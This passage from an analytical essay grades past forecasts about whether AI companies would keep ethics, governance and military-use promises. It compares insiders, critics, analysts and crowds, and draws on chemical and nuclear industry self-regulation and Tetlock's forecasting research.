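| Fight for the Future, 2020 | Critic | Amazon's police moratorium was a stunt | Incentives | Wrong | No deadline |
| Pew's majority, 2020 | Surveyed experts | Most AI would not put the public good first by 2030 | Incentives | Open | Due in 2030 |
| Godwin, 2020 | Surveyed expert | Abuses would lead to a patchwork of rules | Pressure | Right | No deadline |
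| CSET's experts, 2021 | Surveyed experts | 46% chance of a staff protest over Pentagon work | Base rates | Open | Never resolved |
| Benaich and Hogarth, 2018 | Investors | A laboratory would "go dark" over geopolitics | Incentives | Mixed | On time |
| Hogarth and Benaich, 2019 | Investors | A major company would change its governance | Pressure | Right | Missed |
| Gartner, 2021 | Market analyst | All AI hires would need responsible AI expertise | Intentions | Wrong | Missed |
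| Forrester, 2021 | Market analyst | Five large companies would offer bias bounties | Intentions | Mixed | Missed |
| Metaculus users, 2020 | Crowd | No major company would adopt a windfall clause | Base rates | Right | On time |
| Foretell users, 2020 | Crowd | Papers would rise relative to job advertisements | Base rates | Right | On time |
| Foretell users, 2021 | Crowd | 25% chance of a staff protest over Pentagon work | Base rates | Open | Never resolved |

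The scores below count a mixed verdict as half right and ignore open ones.

| Type | Right | Mixed | Wrong | Open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, in private | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Insiders, in public | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 17% |
| Governance researchers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Too few |
| Critics | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 69% |
| Surveyed experts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Too few |
| Analysts and investors | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
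| Crowds | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Too few |

OpenAI's founders forecast their company's conduct much better in private than in public. This would still be true if the Charter were scored as fully right, which would raise the public score to 33%, or if the table included Karpathy's half-right email about Tesla, which would lower the private score to 70%. But the private messages are a biased sample. They came out through a lawsuit in which each side wanted to show what the other had been planning, so messages that foreshadowed later events were more likely to become public.

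The critics' lead over analysts and investors is much less secure. Irpan raised his point as a worry, so a strict grader might not count it as a forecast, which would lower the critics' score from 69% to 64%. The score falls to 58% if the grader also excludes TechCrunch's forecast that profit would influence OpenAI's decisions, since that could hardly have turned out false. If Greenfield's claim then counts as wrong because Axon contradicted it within three months, the critics drop to 50%, level with the analysts and investors. A more lenient grader could instead exclude the claim that Amazon's moratorium was a stunt, since it is not quite a prediction that Amazon would soon end it, and this would raise the original 69% to 79%.

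Most of the critics also didn't say when their predictions would come true, which is the harder part of forecasting. Sixteen of the 27 forecasts had no deadline, including seven of the critics' eight, and the eighth, Mittelstadt's, said only "near term". Of the eight forecasts that had a deadline and a verdict, four were on time and four missed. Analysts and investors made three of the four that missed, but they at least gave dates that could be checked.

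The investors have done better on other subjects. By July 2026 the State of AI Report had graded ten forecasts about industry, including products and company behaviour, and counted seven hits and one partial hit. It lists choosing the right trend but the wrong company as a common fault in its misses, and forecasts about ethics could easily have the same fault. In 2018, someone who expected an AI company to defy the Pentagon over weapons would probably have named Google, not Anthropic, which didn't yet exist.

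### Five kinds of reasoning

| Reasoning from | Right | Mixed | Wrong | Open | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Sutskever's private email on openness | Altman's public statement on openness |
| Incentives | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | EFF on corporate secrecy | Fight for the Future on Amazon |
| Power | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Musk on the power to leave | Sutskever and Brockman's reply to him |
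| Base rates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Metaculus users on the windfall clause | Earlier years' figures for papers per job advertisement |
| Pressure | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Floridi on the EU's guidelines | Wagner on the need for scandals |

Incentives look like a better guide than intentions, with four right and one wrong against two right and three wrong. But these numbers are tiny. If the two kinds of reasoning were equally good, and six of those ten forecasts still came true, the chance of a result at least this favourable to incentives would be

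$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{2}+\binom{5}{5}\binom{5}{1}}{\binom{10}{6}} = \frac{50+5}{210} \approx 26\%$$

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. Statements of intention were useful when the speaker had nothing to gain from the listener's approval. Sutskever was telling colleagues what he thought they should do, whereas Altman was describing a new organisation to the public and possible recruits. Gartner and Forrester similarly seem to have trusted their clients' stated plans too much.

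Reasoning from incentives worked best when a promise became more expensive to keep, as openness did once language models were worth billions of dollars. It failed to predict the behavior of Amazon, which had little money at stake, and would have failed to predict Anthropic's refusal in 2026. Incentives can also conflict. Bostrom noted that secrecy protects products but makes it harder to recruit researchers. A forecaster who expects a company to follow its interests also has to predict which interest will prevail, and when.

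Forecasters who based their predictions on who held power needed to look beyond the legal documents. Early reports about DeepMind's ethics board assumed its formal authority would give it real influence over Google. OpenAI's board also had formal authority in 2023, but the staff's threat to leave mattered more, as Musk had expected. Formal authority mattered more when it belonged to someone the company couldn't replace, such as the attorneys general who insisted on nonprofit control.

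Base rates are hard to beat over a short period, because companies usually keep doing what they did last year. Over a longer period, small yearly chances of change add up, as they did with changes in governance. Forecasts based on past figures can also miss a sudden change, as they did with the ratio of papers to job advertisements.

Public pressure was better at getting companies to make promises than at getting them to keep them, as Google's weapons pledge shows. Legal pressure lasted longer, and in the EU it arose without the scandals that Wagner expected would be needed.

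### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

A forecaster in 2018 could have looked up how self-regulation had worked in other industries. The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a series of accidents damaged its reputation. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, killed thousands of people. A board member of the industry's trade association described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required every member to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but let each company set its own targets and assess its own progress.

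King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether joining the programme made companies cleaner. They used US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 were members. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They counted a plant as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than this, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

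Members of Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical companies. In some statistical models, they appeared to improve more slowly, but King and Lenox advised caution about this result because it disappeared when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. They also found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Such companies had more to gain from looking responsible, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they were following the code.

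Members may have looked dirtier in the study because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also didn't measure the programme's other goals, such as preventing accidents. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the study doesn't show that the industry failed to improve. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the fall was mainly due to public pressure and greater efficiency (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

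The nuclear industry's scheme has a much better reputation. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit plants and monitor their data. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes a closed annual meeting where INPO shows the utilities' chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities gave INPO this authority because they recognised that one company's accident would hurt them all.

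INPO also had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's work, noted that it had fewer companies to oversee and that regulation limited competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also backed INPO, an advantage that Askell and colleagues stressed too. INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

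*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. The head of the NRC told Camacho that INPO's checks were "way more intrusive" than the regulator's own. But the NRC has a reason to praise INPO, because the agency is using the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections. The lack of a serious American accident since 1979 doesn't show how much INPO contributed, because the government was regulating the same plants.

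INPO may also depend on its members remembering why they need it. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined its supplier scheme. Several of the others were start-ups that said it was too early to commit or didn't answer. Ellis (2015) asked in the subtitle of *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why the model works and why it can't be replicated.

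Other studies had broadly similar findings. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified weaknesses in Responsible Care, including the difficulty of getting companies to act together. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, listed three general problems: bad companies join to look good, members make less effort than they claim, and outsiders benefit without contributing. Nash found that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. King concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes had a credible outside threat and an impartial way to check compliance.

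Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, went further in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, arguing from the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and other harmful products that society should not trust companies to govern AI themselves. He explained that investors often take their profits long before anyone makes a company pay for the harm it caused. This is a good reason for outside rules, but his examples can't show how often companies fail to govern themselves, because they leave out the dangerous products that companies handled well.

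A forecaster who knew the chemical and nuclear cases in 2018 would have done fairly well on AI. AI companies competed fiercely and had no specialist regulator, so they looked much more like chemical companies than nuclear utilities. The forecaster would have expected the Partnership on AI to have little effect on its members, and would have put more faith in promises that an outside authority could enforce, such as OpenAI's nonprofit control. King and Lenox warned that studies like theirs would be almost impossible in industries without public data, a problem that Wang and colleagues ran into with the White House commitments.

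The same forecaster would probably have been too pessimistic about the face recognition pledges of 2020, because the research covered codes shared by a whole industry, while the pledges were separate promises by companies that knew the public was watching each of them. The research also provided little evidence about how long a promise lasts. Someone relying on it might have correctly expected Google to give up its weapons pledge without knowing whether that would take two years or ten.

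The chemical industry's later history shows why forecasters shouldn't treat base rates as permanent. By 2002 the industry's programme had added third-party checks for security, and King wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme improve. If so, forecasts based on their results would have become less accurate partly because the industry had acted on the research.

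### Experts, simple rules and crowds

Tetlock's research on political experts is the best-known evidence on who forecasts well. He asked about 280 people who worked on politics and economics to predict events such as elections, wars and changes in inflation. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), which includes an essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports 28,000 predictions. Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007) reports 82,361, about three times as many, probably because many questions had three possible outcomes and the experts gave a probability for each.

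The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were barely more accurate than well-informed people from other fields.

How the experts thought mattered more than their qualifications or politics. Tetlock found that "foxes", who combined many ideas and doubted themselves more, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big theory. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%. Statistical models did better than both groups.

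The economist John Cochrane objected that the test was unfair to hedgehogs. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), he thought that nobody could reliably predict events such as recessions, and that a good theory is more useful for conditional questions, such as what a large stimulus would do to the economy. Tschoegl and Armstrong argued that a hedgehog who sincerely makes the case for an unusual outcome helps people see the range of what could happen, even if that outcome is unlikely. They also noted that Tetlock could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

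Cochrane's point fits the AI critics well. "Companies follow the money" is a hedgehog's theory, and it did badly when Greenfield applied it to every ethics panel in every circumstance. It would have been much stronger as a conditional forecast that Google would drop its weapons pledge if military AI became a large market. But the critics rarely stated their conditions, and someone would still have had to forecast the size of the market.

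Tetlock's later work for US intelligence agencies identified superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, made up of superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. Thirty-eight of their 172 questions have now resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that neither beat a simple rule of predicting no change or a continuing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over the other.

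On AI, experts did better than superforecasters. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four measures, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar order over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic about progress, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. So although OpenAI's public forecasts of its own conduct were poor, insiders' public forecasts of their technology were good. Insiders had more to gain from hiding their plans to become less open than from hiding how quickly their models were improving.

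No known published study has compared AI experts with superforecasters at predicting how companies behave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and the public, but the panel's early results are about AI's progress and effects on society. Page's study of protests over Pentagon work is closer, but it compared experts with ordinary Foretell users, and the question never resolved.

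One survey did ask about a company's decision about itself. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| OpenAI's risk rating | Median forecast that it would rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, low to medium | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
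| Acting without human control, low to medium | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Some respondents predicted that OpenAI would avoid reporting higher risks, giving too much weight to its incentive to do so. Epoch AI thought the main error was a technical one, underestimating how much the models could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The persuasion question could not be resolved because OpenAI had changed the framework it depended on, which is a risk for any forecast that relies on a company's own rules.

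### Promises that companies kept

The critics may look accurate only because companies let most promises lapse, in which case anyone who doubted every promise would have done as well. The promises that companies kept provide a test of this.

Eleven promises have a reasonably clear status in late 2026. Companies have kept five of them so far:

- the face recognition pledges of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft
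- OpenAI's nonprofit control
- Anthropic's two limits on military use, counted together

They dropped or weakened the other six:

- Google's exclusion of weapons
- OpenAI's promise to share what it developed
- OpenAI's original profit caps
- OpenAI's ban on military use
- Meta's ban on military use
- Anthropic's general promise to pause

A cynic who gave each of the eleven promises a 10% chance of being kept would have a Brier score of 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% throughout. The three face recognition pledges came in the same week for much the same reasons, so they arguably count as one case. That would lower the cynic's score to 0.28, which is still worse than 0.25. If Anthropic later gave up its military limits as well, the score would fall to 0.19, which is better. These promises also attracted the most attention, and promises that nobody was watching may have been dropped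 more often.

Doubting every promise was therefore a poor strategy for the best-known ones, at least so far. A better rule would have been to expect a company to keep a promise if doing so required little sacrifice or if an outsider could enforce it. This rule correctly predicts nine of the eleven outcomes. It fails for Anthropic's military limits, which the company kept even though they required a large sacrifice and no outsider could enforce them. It also fails for Meta's ban, which Meta didn't keep even though doing so would probably have required little sacrifice.

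The rule's success is partly hindsight, because it was drawn from the cases it explains. It would also have been harder to apply at the time, since Google's weapons pledge looked fairly cheap in 2018 and a forecaster using the rule might have expected Google to keep it. Even so, both parts of the rule were available then. Critics of AI companies were already writing about money, and research on the chemical and nuclear power industries had shown the importance of outside enforcement.

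None of the 27 forecasts predicted that a company would keep one named promise and drop another, so they can't show whether anyone could have known in advance which promises companies would keep. Ochigame came closest, expecting companies to accept mild rules but resist bans on their products.
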